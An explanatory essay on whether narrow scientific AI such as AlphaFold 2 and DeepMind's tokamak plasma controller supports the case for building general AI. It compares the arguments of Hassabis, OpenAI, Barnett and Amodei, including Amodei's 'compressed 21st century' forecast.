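# Whether narrow scientific AI successes are evidence for the benefits of general AI

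## The systems, the terms and the question

Narrow scientific AI is AI built and trained for one scientific task. Two such systems recur in arguments about the future of AI. AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and a neural network controlled the superheated plasma inside an experimental fusion machine in Switzerland. Both came from DeepMind, the London company that Google acquired in 2014. Some AI developers cite them as early results of a programme that aims at general AI, a system able to do almost any cognitive task at or above human level. Critics of the programme cite them as proof that large benefits can arrive without general AI. Others reply that neither conclusion follows, because scientific progress is limited mostly by a lack of experiments, data and money.

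### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Determining a single structure in the laboratory takes months to years, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). By then, experimenters had solved the structures of about 100,000 unique proteins, out of billions of known sequences. Predicting the shape from the sequence alone had been an open problem for more than 50 years.

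AlphaFold 2 starts from a protein's sequence, a string with one letter for each amino acid. Standard programs search large databases for the sequences of evolutionarily related proteins and align them position by position. The alignment holds a clue to the protein's shape. *Starting at Go*, an article on how machine learning took over the field, explains that two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together in evolution, even when they are far apart along the chain. AlphaFold can also use a few structures of related proteins as templates if laboratories have already solved them.

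The network then works on two tables at once. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the chain. The other has an entry for every pair of positions and represents how the two relate in space. A processing block called the Evoformer, which the network repeats 48 times, passes information back and forth between the tables, so that patterns of joint change in the sequences sharpen the pair table and the pair table guides the next reading of the sequences. Many of the updates rest on simple geometry. If *d* stands for distance, any three points *i*, *j* and *k* in space must satisfy

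*d*(*i*,*k*) ≤ *d*(*i*,*j*) + *d*(*j*,*k*)

so information about two sides of a triangle constrains the third. The Evoformer accordingly revises each pair by looking at the triangles to which it belongs.

The final part of the network turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid body, starts with all of them at the same point, and moves and rotates them into place. The output then goes back through the whole network for further passes, which markedly improve accuracy. The program gives the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen and a confidence score for each amino acid. Jumper and colleagues checked these scores on 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data and found a correlation of 0.76 between a chain's confidence and its true accuracy, so biologists can judge fairly well which predictions to trust.

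The training examples came from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where experimenters deposit the structures they solve. DeepMind used structures released up to the end of April 2018. It then used a first trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 further sequences, and trained the final network on a mixture of the confident predictions and the archive structures.

The decisive test was CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest held every two years. Its organisers choose structures that laboratories have solved but not yet made public, so entrants cannot have seen them. AlphaFold's median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The measure leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of positions in each protein, which lowers every entrant's reported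 error. On a larger set of 3,144 later protein chains without close relatives in the training data, AlphaFold's median error was 1.46 ångströms. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

AlphaFold 2 has limits that matter for what people infer from it. Its accuracy drops substantially when the search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and it is much weaker on proteins whose shape comes mainly from contact with other chains. It also addresses only part of the protein-folding problem, because it predicts the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank but does not explain how the chain folds into that structure.

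### The plasma controller

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma of hydrogen hotter than the core of the Sun. The plasma is unstable, and if it touches the wall it loses heat and may damage the machine. Engineers conventionally calculate the coil currents in advance, design separate controllers for the plasma's position and current, and usually add another control loop for its shape. They must repeat much of this work whenever they want a different shape.

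In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced this assembly with one neural network. The team came from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, which runs a research machine called TCV (Tokamak à Configuration Variable). Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a formula scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the program to raise its score. A designer first wrote the aims of an experiment, such as the plasma's current and shape, into the scoring formula. The team then trained the program in a simulator that the Swiss physicists had built from the known equations of the plasma and the coils. Because the simulator was slow, the team ran 5,000 copies in parallel, and training generally took one to three days.

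Two design choices let the trained network work outside the simulator. The team varied the simulated plasma's pressure and resistivity from run to run and added the noise and delays of the real sensors, so the network had to learn a policy that worked under all these conditions. They also trained two networks together. The larger one estimated the long-run reward of each possible action and was used only to train the smaller one, which chose the actions. Only the smaller network ran on the machine, where it had 50 microseconds to compute each command.

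In the experiments a conventional controller first formed the plasma and then handed over. From that moment the network read some 90 magnetic and current measurements and set the voltages of all 19 control coils, 10,000 times a second, with no further training on the real machine. In a basic test its typical error in the plasma's outline was 0.75 centimetres, where the team had aimed for 2. Separately trained versions then produced:

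- strongly elongated plasmas, which hold heat better but are harder to keep stable;
- a shape close to the one planned for ITER, the large international tokamak under construction;
- "negative triangularity", a cross-section that physicists study for its good confinement;
- a "snowflake", which spreads the plasma's exhaust over several points on the wall;
- "droplets", two separate plasmas in the vessel at once, which the network held for the full 200 milliseconds of the test.

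DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022) reports the first stabilisation of droplets in TCV. Degrave and colleagues grant that existing methods could probably have done it too, but with a great deal of design work. The demonstrated gain was therefore more flexibility and less engineering effort.

None of this produced usable fusion energy. EUROfusion's *EPFL and DeepMind use AI to control plasmas for nuclear fusion* describes TCV, which is used to study plasmas, as a research facility, and Degrave and colleagues mention power production only as something a future controller might try to maximise. The claim that AI has brought fusion power nearer is therefore a prediction about the eventual value of better plasma control.

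### Narrow, general, agent and tool

A narrow, or specialized, system is built and trained for one task or one family of tasks. Aguirre (2025) gives AlphaFold as an example in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building general AI, and adds that a narrow system needs retraining before it can do anything else. A general-purpose model is trained on broad data, and people can use it for many unrelated tasks without retraining it. It is usually a large language model, such as GPT-4 or Claude.

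General AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), is a stronger notion, and writers define it differently. Aguirre's "full" AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and can acquire new skills. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), uses "Exceptional AGI", which matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. So a discovery made with a general-purpose model is not yet a discovery made by AGI, and whether it counts as a step towards AGI depends on the definition used.

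An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition. OpenAI stresses systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) includes an older textbook definition, under which an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. The plasma controller is an agent under the textbook definition, though a very narrow one, but not under Anthropic's, since it contains no language model.

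Tool AI is AI designed to stay under human direction and to leave goals and key decisions to people. Aguirre defines it more broadly than narrow AI, as a combination of narrow systems, general-purpose AI of roughly human competence, and guaranteed control. Someone who wants tools instead of AGI may therefore still want systems more general than AlphaFold.

### Breadth, skill and autonomy

Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating "more advanced AI" as a single quantity. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade AI systems separately on generality (how many kinds of task they can do), performance (how well they do them) and autonomy (how much they can do without a person). Aguirre distinguishes the same three properties and reserves the term AGI for systems that are high on all of them.

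Existing AI systems can be equally autonomous but differ in generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score both properties from 0 to 5. They give AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, a 3 for autonomy, because it plays without supervision although people start and end the games, and a 1 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with access to tools, scores 3 on both. They do not score AlphaFold or the plasma controller, but their scales allow a rough estimate for each.

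| System | Breadth | Skill | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | One task | Above the best scientists at that task | Very low: it returns a prediction and takes no action |
| TCV plasma controller | One task on one machine | Within the accuracy its designers wanted, over an unusual range of shapes | High for about a second at a time, towards targets that people fixed beforehand |
| "Full" AGI as Aguirre defines it | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Top human expert or better | High |

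AlphaFold's skill rating is fairly secure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* counts it as superhuman at predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists it as "Superhuman Narrow AI" beside the chess program Stockfish. The comparison is with scientists who predict structures, not with those who measure them.

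The controller is harder to classify, because its training method is more general than any network it produces. Each network handled one set of targets on one tokamak, but the team made the next one mostly by changing the goal and training again. A reader could reasonably count the experiment as a success for either general learning methods or narrow systems.

### Three rival inferences

DeepMind's founding programme rests on the inference that because AI has helped, general AI will help more. Aguirre quotes its mission as "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". When the plasma result appeared, Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, presented it in the company's announcement as one in a series of successes across biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics that had shown AI's potential to accelerate science. The argument depends on generalising from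 several narrow systems to AI as such. That step is valid only if whatever made those systems work will also be present, and stronger, in a system that is far broader and more autonomous.

The argument that general AI is not needed because narrow AI has helped starts from the same successes. Aguirre holds that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task a person can do, developers can probably devise a way to score performance and train a narrow system to beat people at it. He also thinks that AI tools can deliver the beneficial technologies AGI's supporters promise, without AGI. AlphaFold's task closely fits his description of a well-defined task because it had an agreed measure of error and an archive of right answers. It is still unclear how many important scientific problems are like that, and who does the work of putting the others into that form.

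"Neither follows, because something else limits science" is a claim about the bottleneck, the step that sets the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become. DeepMind's account of the fusion work describes fusion research as limited by researchers' ability to run experiments, since TCV can sustain a plasma for up to three seconds and then needs 15 minutes to cool down and reset. That comes to about twelve seconds of plasma an hour at best, and a better controller does not change that figure. But the team got round part of the shortage by training in a simulator, so a bottleneck of this kind is not always fixed. AlphaFold is also mixed evidence, since it spares biologists many slow measurements but could learn only because others had spent decades making them.

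The two inferences about general AI do not strictly contradict each other, because general AI might well add something even if specialized tools deliver most of the benefit. One inference concerns how much general AI would add, and the other concerns whether people could do without it. The camps disagree about the size of the extra benefit, meaning what general AI would achieve beyond what specialized tools and human scientists would achieve without it. If the bottleneck argument is right, that extra benefit could be small even for a very capable system.

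## The case for building general intelligence first

DeepMind's plan for science long predates its scientific results. In a conversation at Stanford University (McDowell, 2026), Hassabis recalled pitching the company to venture capitalists in 2010 with a two-step mission, to solve intelligence and then everything else. He said the investors were confused, but he meant it literally. Solving intelligence meant building AGI, and "everything else" meant mainly the big open questions in science and medicine.

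He had a personal reason for wanting to build general intelligence first. He was drawn to physics at school, but found more large questions, such as the nature of time, than one person could work on in a lifetime. He decided that building a tool to help the best experts in every field would be a better use of his career than working on any single question.

### From games to proteins

DeepMind started with games because they have clear scores and a program can practise them safely any number of times. Its first notable system learned to play Atari video games from the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen, without access to the games' internal data. Packt, which published Martin Ford's book of interviews, quotes Hassabis calling games "just our training domain" for general algorithms that DeepMind would apply to real problems. In *Google's Intelligence Designer* (2014), he had already predicted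 that AI would greatly speed up the search for cures for disease.

The turning point in his account is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in 2016. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, far too many for any computer to examine. AlphaGo learned from human games which moves were plausible, improved by playing against itself, and searched only the promising lines of play. In *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality* (2024), Hassabis and James Manyika, who oversees research at Google, recall feeling after the match that the methods were ready for open problems in science. Hassabis told Scientific American that DeepMind started AlphaFold "roughly the day after" the team came home (*One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*).

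He thought the two problems had the same form. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) estimates that an average protein could fold in roughly 10<sup>300</sup> ways. A program again had to learn which small part of those possibilities was worth considering.

Hassabis has stated the mission in much the same words ever since. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) presented games as a stepping stone for a laboratory that set out to build AGI. In a remark published by the University of Cambridge, he called AGI "the ultimate general purpose tool" for understanding the universe. Fortune (2026) reports that he repeated the two-step formula in February 2026.

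Manyika and Hassabis (2026), in *AI is transforming science*, call AlphaFold their "first major proof point" of AI's power to advance science. AlphaFold plainly supports that claim about AI. Hassabis (2026) takes the further step to AGI in *From games to biology and beyond*, an essay for AlphaGo's tenth anniversary. He grants that DeepMind's scientific models are "highly specialized", but argues that limitless clean energy, or cures for diseases that nobody yet understands, will require general systems that find connections between fields and help to form new hypotheses.

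### The argument step by step

Put together and filled out where he leaves a step unstated, these remarks make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A shortage of intelligence holds back many different unsolved problems.
2. Each new specialized tool needs its own experts, data and years of work.
3. A general system could carry methods from one field to another, choose which questions to pursue, and design specialized tools itself.
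4. General AI would therefore be worth more than the sum of the separate tools that people could build without it.

In a 2017 *Financial Times* essay, *The mind in the machine*, Hassabis argued that intelligence is in short supply. Climate change, the economy and Alzheimer's disease are so complex, he wrote, that even the world's top experts struggle to master everything a breakthrough would require. AlphaFold supports him, at least for one problem. Hassabis recalled at Stanford that most people expected to wait another 10 or 20 years for enough data and the right algorithms, but DeepMind succeeded with the roughly 150,000 structures already in a public archive. Any laboratory could have trained a program on the same data, so a better method made the difference. This is a single case, though, and DeepMind chose it partly because the data were available.

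AlphaFold's history also gives some support to the claim that specialized tools take a lot of work to build. DeepMind needed about four years, from 2016 to 2020, on top of the decades of measurement behind the archive. But AlphaFold also shows that one such tool can help with many kinds of research. By Hassabis's count, more than 3 million researchers have used its database, for work ranging from malaria vaccines to enzymes that digest plastic. He looks for "root node" problems, whose solutions open up whole new branches of research. If science has a fairly small number of these, the world may need far fewer specialized tools than it has unsolved problems.

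A simple cost comparison shows what the argument depends on. Suppose there are *n* problems and a dedicated tool for each costs *c*. A general system costs *G* to build, and then *s* for the data, experiments and computing that each problem still requires. The general system is cheaper if

*G* + *ns* < *nc*, which means *n* > *G* / (*c* − *s*)

so long as *s* is smaller than *c*. If expert labour makes up most of a tool's cost, a general system saves a great deal on every problem and soon repays its own cost. If measurement makes up most of it, *s* is nearly as large as *c*, and the number of problems needed to justify the general system becomes enormous. AlphaFold had both kinds of cost. A general AI might have replaced the DeepMind team, but it would still have needed the archive or some substitute for it.

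This comparison leaves out problems that no specialized tool could solve, where Hassabis's case is strongest. He expects the biggest advances of the next 10 to 20 years to come from combining distant fields, as Renaissance polymaths did. A tool trained on one field's data cannot identify when a method from another field would help.

AlphaFold provides almost no evidence for or against the claim about what general systems could do, because people chose the question, transferred the method and designed the network. Hassabis had wanted to work on protein folding since he was a student at Cambridge, and he and his colleagues saw its resemblance to Go. Supporters can reply that choosing questions and designing networks are cognitive tasks, and that Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. Such a system could by definition do what AlphaFold's designers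 did. The reply is valid, but we cannot learn from a definition whether anyone can build the system, or when, or at what cost.

Hassabis notes that two of DeepMind's specialized programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, first reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and that a version of the general-purpose model Gemini reached gold standard in 2025. This is some evidence that general models can overtake specialized ones, in a field where answers are unusually easy to check. Hassabis still expects specialized tools to survive. He thinks a future general system that needed a protein's structure would run AlphaFold.

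### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it presents faster science as one of the main ways this will happen. It emphasizes speed more than Hassabis does, and deep unsolved questions less. In a post on GPT-5 and science, OpenAI argues that if AI shortens the time from an idea to a tested result, "the benefits compound across society", because health, energy and national security all draw on research.

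In September 2025 OpenAI set up a unit called OpenAI for Science. Weil (2025), the executive who started it, described the aim as building "the next great scientific instrument". This instrument would combine OpenAI's most advanced general models with existing scientific tools and workflows. OpenAI's *Speeding Up Science (with link)* adds the goal of compressing decades of discovery into a few years. Dario Amodei of the rival company Anthropic has set out the same hope in more detail. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery* lists mathematics, physics, biology and chemistry among the fields the instrument should serve. OpenAI hopes to serve many fields with the same general models, whereas DeepMind built a separate system for proteins.

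OpenAI has made more modest claims for its products so far. In April 2026 it launched a reasoning model for biology and drug discovery, named after the chemist Rosalind Franklin. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that the new models would help scientists get through time-consuming analysis faster but would not replace expert judgement or real-world validation. OpenAI is building general AI, yet it chose to offer biologists a model aimed at their own field, which suggests that breadth alone did not give them everything they needed.

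OpenAI's post on GPT-5 also complicates its own argument by noting that turning the right idea into a product or treatment can take years. An AI that produces more good ideas won't shorten that delay unless it also speeds up testing, manufacturing and approval. The post cites a survey in which 60% of Americans said that scientific and medical breakthroughs reach them too slowly, but this shows demand for faster progress and is little evidence that general AI would provide it.

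### The argument from missing industries

A different argument for general AI starts from that delay. Barnett (2026) made it in March of that year, in the comments under his post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good. He was replying to a commenter, Guy Raveh, who had suggested that society could speed up beneficial tools like AlphaFold while slowing down large language models. Barnett expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general-purpose digital agents that can replace human workers in many kinds of jobs.

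Barnett argues that medicine depends on industries far outside medical research. Most MRI scanners, for example, contain superconducting magnets cooled by liquid helium. He argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put scanners into hospitals, because nobody had built helium liquefaction plants on a large scale and research alone would not have created them. For similar reasons, he predicts that better medical AI on its own will not cure cancer or reverse ageing. Agents that could work anywhere in the economy would help build all the supporting industries at once.

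This argument does not treat AlphaFold as the first of a larger set of benefits. It also does not require a machine with Einstein's imagination, because the scarce input is ordinary skilled labour in very large amounts. The objection that medicine is not held back by a lack of clever ideas therefore does not defeat it, though that objection is a bigger problem for Hassabis's version.

The MRI example shows only that the economy of 1925 could not support a technology that needed later industries. The economy of 2026 is vastly larger, and a new drug can often use factories, hospitals and supply chains that already exist. Barnett's point is therefore most convincing for advances that need industries nobody has yet built, and he does not estimate how common those are. Digital agents would also not be enough by themselves, because they could design a helium plant and manage its construction, but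 people or machines would still have to do the physical work.

Barnett also argues that general agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful, so removing the danger would also remove much of the benefit. If he is right, Raveh's plan would give up most of what AI could offer.

### Hassabis's own reservations

Hassabis's position is closer to Raveh's than it may seem. He said at Stanford that, given a magic wand, he would have had AGI built in a research facility "perhaps like a CERN", the international physics laboratory near Geneva. The best scientists would have criticised one another's ideas and tested each step before taking the next. This might have delayed AGI by ten years, but he did not think society would have had to wait for the benefits. Along the way, researchers would have turned parts of the general work into specialized systems "like more AlphaFolds", including some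 for curing diseases.

In his telling, chatbots ended that possibility. Language models worked far better than he had expected, which made the technology commercially valuable and set off one race between companies and another between the United States and China. His argument for AGI as a scientific tool therefore does not support building it at the present speed. Nor does he concede that specialized tools could have come without research on general AI, because the tools he imagined were offshoots of that research.

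In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, he called asking the right question the hardest part of science and said that AI systems did not yet have the creativity to do it. He proposed testing this by training a system only on knowledge from before 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said that systems at the time clearly could not. For the next decade or so, he expected human experts to supply the hypotheses and AI to make those experts perhaps 10 or 100 times more efficient.

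That forecast is hard to reconcile with his view of when AGI will arrive. In a podcast interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he saw a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, although he listed continual learning, long-term planning and better memory among the advances still missing. A system that met his own definition of AGI could form hypotheses as well as the best scientists. If one arrives within five years, human experts will not remain the only source of hypotheses for a whole decade.

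He also thinks the industry has shown too little so far. At Stanford he said AI companies should stop talking hypothetically about curing cancer and actually cure it, and that by now "there should be 20 AlphaFolds".

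## The forecast of a century's progress in a decade

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a biophysicist by training, has put numbers on the hope that Hassabis and OpenAI state more loosely. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He called this the "compressed 21st century". The 5 to 10 years start when what he calls "powerful AI" arrives, which he thought could be as early as 2026 or much later.

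Amodei dislikes the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and loaded with hype, so he uses "powerful AI" instead. He defines it as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and mathematics. It can do anything a remote worker can, such as ordering materials or directing an experiment. It can complete tasks on its own that take days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, which work separately or in teams at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

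Such a system would be high in breadth, skill and autonomy. The definition still allows specialization, because powerful AI might consist of several interacting models, and some copies might have extra training for particular tasks.

### What more intelligence can buy

Amodei rejects the idea that such a system would transform the world in days, because building hardware and running experiments take time. He also rejects the opposite idea, that intelligence beyond the human level would add very little. To find the truth between them, he borrows the economists' notion of marginal returns, meaning how much one more unit of an input adds when the other inputs stay fixed. His example is an air force, which needs both pilots and planes. If each mission takes one of each, then

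missions = min(pilots, planes)

and an eleventh pilot adds nothing to an air force with ten planes. Amodei wants people to ask the same question about intelligence, task by task. He lists five things that could play the part of the planes:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
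- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments slow down technologies that already work, such as nuclear power.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei thinks the main limits in biology are speed, data and complexity, which are connected. An experiment on animals can take months, and one on humans can take years. Measurements are often noisy, and a survey of the proteins in a sample may not show which cells they came from. Human constraints matter later, in clinical trials. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, he named the physical world and human institutions as the biggest constraints on AI's benefits, according to Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes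 A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans* (2025).

Amodei accepts most of the obstacles that sceptics raise, but unlike them, he expects intelligence to get round many of them over time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. The simulator that trained the plasma controller is a small example of this, but physicists already had the equations for it, and nobody has an equivalent set for a whole living cell.

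### From ten times the discoveries to a century of progress

Amodei's argument about biology starts from the field's history. He estimates that biologists make about one major enabling discovery a year, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of progress in the field. Most are techniques for measuring or altering living things. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing, advanced microscopes, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. A few are ideas, such as the germ theory of disease.

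He then claims that these discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented, creative researchers. Powerful AI would supply the researchers. The forecast follows by simple multiplication:

10 discoveries a year × 10 years = 1 discovery a year × 100 years

A century of progress in a decade is the same rate as 50 years of progress in 5. Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. Running more projects in parallel produces more discoveries, but the experiments in each project still take time.

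Some readers thought this too cautious. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei gives no reason why AI should stay near the level of the best humans for the whole period. Amodei grants in a footnote that AI will probably help to build better AI, but predicts that this will matter less than people imagine because other limits will take over. That is a reasonable answer for biology, where a smarter system would still have to wait for cells to grow, though it would probably waste fewer experiments.

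Amodei acknowledges that the tenfold figure is a guess, and he supports it with four observations about past discoveries. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. Successful projects were often small, and few people expected much of them. Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, did not depend on one another, so researchers could have pursued them at the same time.

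These observations fit the claim that intelligence is scarce, but they fit other explanations too. A researcher with one major discovery usually finds it easier to get money and good colleagues, so a second success doesn't reflect ability alone. Amodei blames some delays on a lack of support from other scientists, as with mRNA vaccines. In such cases the idea already existed, and more intelligence would have helped only by winning over the doubters or making their support unnecessary. His examples are also all successes, so they don't show how many equally clever small projects failed.

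The step from ten times the discoveries to ten times the progress is weaker still. Amodei says that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the enabling discoveries. That holds only if trials, manufacturing and the rest speed up as well, and people who see other bottlenecks in science disagree with him on this point. He replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

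His prediction for cancer shows how loosely a "century of progress" translates into particular cures. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and he thinks reductions of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases are possible. But a 2% annual fall, continued for a century, gives

1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup> ≈ 87%

and 50 years of it gives only about 64%. The trend alone therefore does not reach his figure, and the remainder would have to come from treatments better than the trend implies, such as the highly selective drugs he hopes will stop cancers in their infancy. Amodei says openly that his list of predictions, which also includes a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 years, does not rest on any rigorous method.

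### Where the argument needs an agent

Many biologists doubt that AI can transform their field, because they think it can analyse data but cannot produce more or better data. Amodei thinks they have the wrong kind of AI in mind. He is describing a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new ways to measure things.

Parts of his argument clearly require such an agent. His tenfold estimate assumes many more researchers, each choosing questions and following up results, and a program that predicts protein structures does neither. Other parts require less. Noticing that a bacterial immune system could serve as a gene editor took knowledge of more than one field, but a general-purpose model could have suggested the idea to a human biologist without being able to act on its own.

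Specialized tools could also satisfy the tenfold estimate if they made existing biologists ten times as productive. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, argues that techniques such as CRISPR ultimately come from a deeper understanding of how cells work, and that AI models of cell and molecular biology would make such techniques much easier to invent. The most ambitious of these models would be a virtual cell, on which scientists could run experiments by computer. To collect the data for one, biologists would first need faster experiments and better ways of dealing with complexity. These are two of the limits on progress that Amodei identifies, so an approach based on specialized tools faces them too.

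Amodei does not include AlphaFold in his list of enabling discoveries. He cites it, together with DeepMind's protein-design program AlphaProteo, as a "proof of principle", and adds that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. AlphaFold shows high returns to a better method on one important problem, where a learned system outperformed decades of careful physical modelling. But it is close to the data-analysis tool that Amodei says he does not have in mind. Its predictions still weaken the sceptics' complaint about data, because they can often substitute for missing measurements.

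Amodei connects AlphaFold to general AI more directly in another footnote, where he says powerful AI might design better specialized tools like AlphaFold. On this view, part of the extra benefit of general AI would be narrow systems that people would otherwise have built later or not at all.

Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes a modest early case. In just under four weeks, one of the company's internal general-purpose models reworked more than 30 open-source programs that predict and design biological molecules, making them about four times faster on average. This could help biologists with little computing power a good deal. But other researchers had built the programs, and speeding them up is a much smaller achievement than designing a new AlphaFold. The figures are also Anthropic's own.

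### Forecasts that rest on different machines

NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer's To Be Cured In 10 Years* reports an even faster-sounding forecast from Hassabis, that AI could compress a decade of pharmaceutical research and development into weeks. It says he points to AlphaFold's more than 200 million predicted structures as an example. Financial Express' *'Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past'* says the claim is about a decade of drug discovery. That narrower version is far more plausible, because development also includes years of trials on people.

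A forecast about finding drug molecules could come true through domain models, which are AI systems trained on one field's data, even if nobody ever built a virtual biologist. Hassabis has also spoken of curing all diseases within about a decade, which he says would take general systems as well as domain models.

OpenAI's hope of compressing decades of discovery is closer to Amodei's, because it relies on general models that work with existing tools. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists* (2026) describes a similar product, in which a general coordinating agent has more than 60 ready-made skills and connectors for fields such as genomics. Anthropic's agents also do more modest work than the virtual biologist. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) reports that the two institutes use them for the analysis,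 annotation and coordination that can make a research project take years.

AlphaFold is better evidence for Hassabis's forecast about drug discovery than for Amodei's, because it is easier to infer from one domain-specific model that similar models will succeed than that an AI will work as an autonomous scientist. Hassabis's forecast is also easier to test soon. Amodei's covers only what happens once powerful AI exists, so slow medical progress before then cannot refute it.

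### What Amodei has said in 2026

In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that AI had improved about as fast as he expected. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that powerful AI is likely if existing trends last "only a year or two longer". It also says that a drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the regulatory system, and that AI will overload this system unless governments reform it. His forecast for patients therefore depends on reform, or on drugs that work so well that regulators approve them unusually fast.

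He has not claimed that the compression is already happening at full speed. At an Anthropic event on 30 June, he said that he did not expect it within two years but that it might come in a decade, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«كلود للبحث العلمي» نموذج مطور لتسريع الأبحاث الطبية واكتشاف الأدوية*. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports that in July he told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of progress every year. He blamed the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it, and the infrastructure around science.

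Anthropic had been a little more optimistic in March, when it wrote in *Introducing our Science Blog* (2026) that the early stages of the compression were becoming visible, with examples including new mathematical proofs and large computational analyses. *Claude accelerates protein design* later noted that most recent AI discoveries had come in areas where people can check results relatively quickly. That is what one would expect from Amodei's list of limits, so fast progress in those areas is weak evidence that medicine will speed up tenfold.

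His public wording then grew bolder. In August he repeated the tenfold estimate on X, and Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* reports that he expected Anthropic's biology work to show early signs of progress in the coming months. Stjepan Kalinic's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* reports that in the same month he called the promise that AI will cure cancer a cliché that most people find deceptive. But on 10 November, in a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, replied that this would be amazing but was unlikely, partly because human trials take time.

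Amodei has kept his dates almost unchanged. In 2024 he imagined that, if powerful AI came early, the whole list of medical advances would be achieved 7 to 12 years from then, between late 2031 and late 2036. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, which is nearly the same period. But if powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, as his June essay suggests, his original estimate of 5 to 10 years after its arrival would end between 2032 and 2038. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 leaves out the end of that range.

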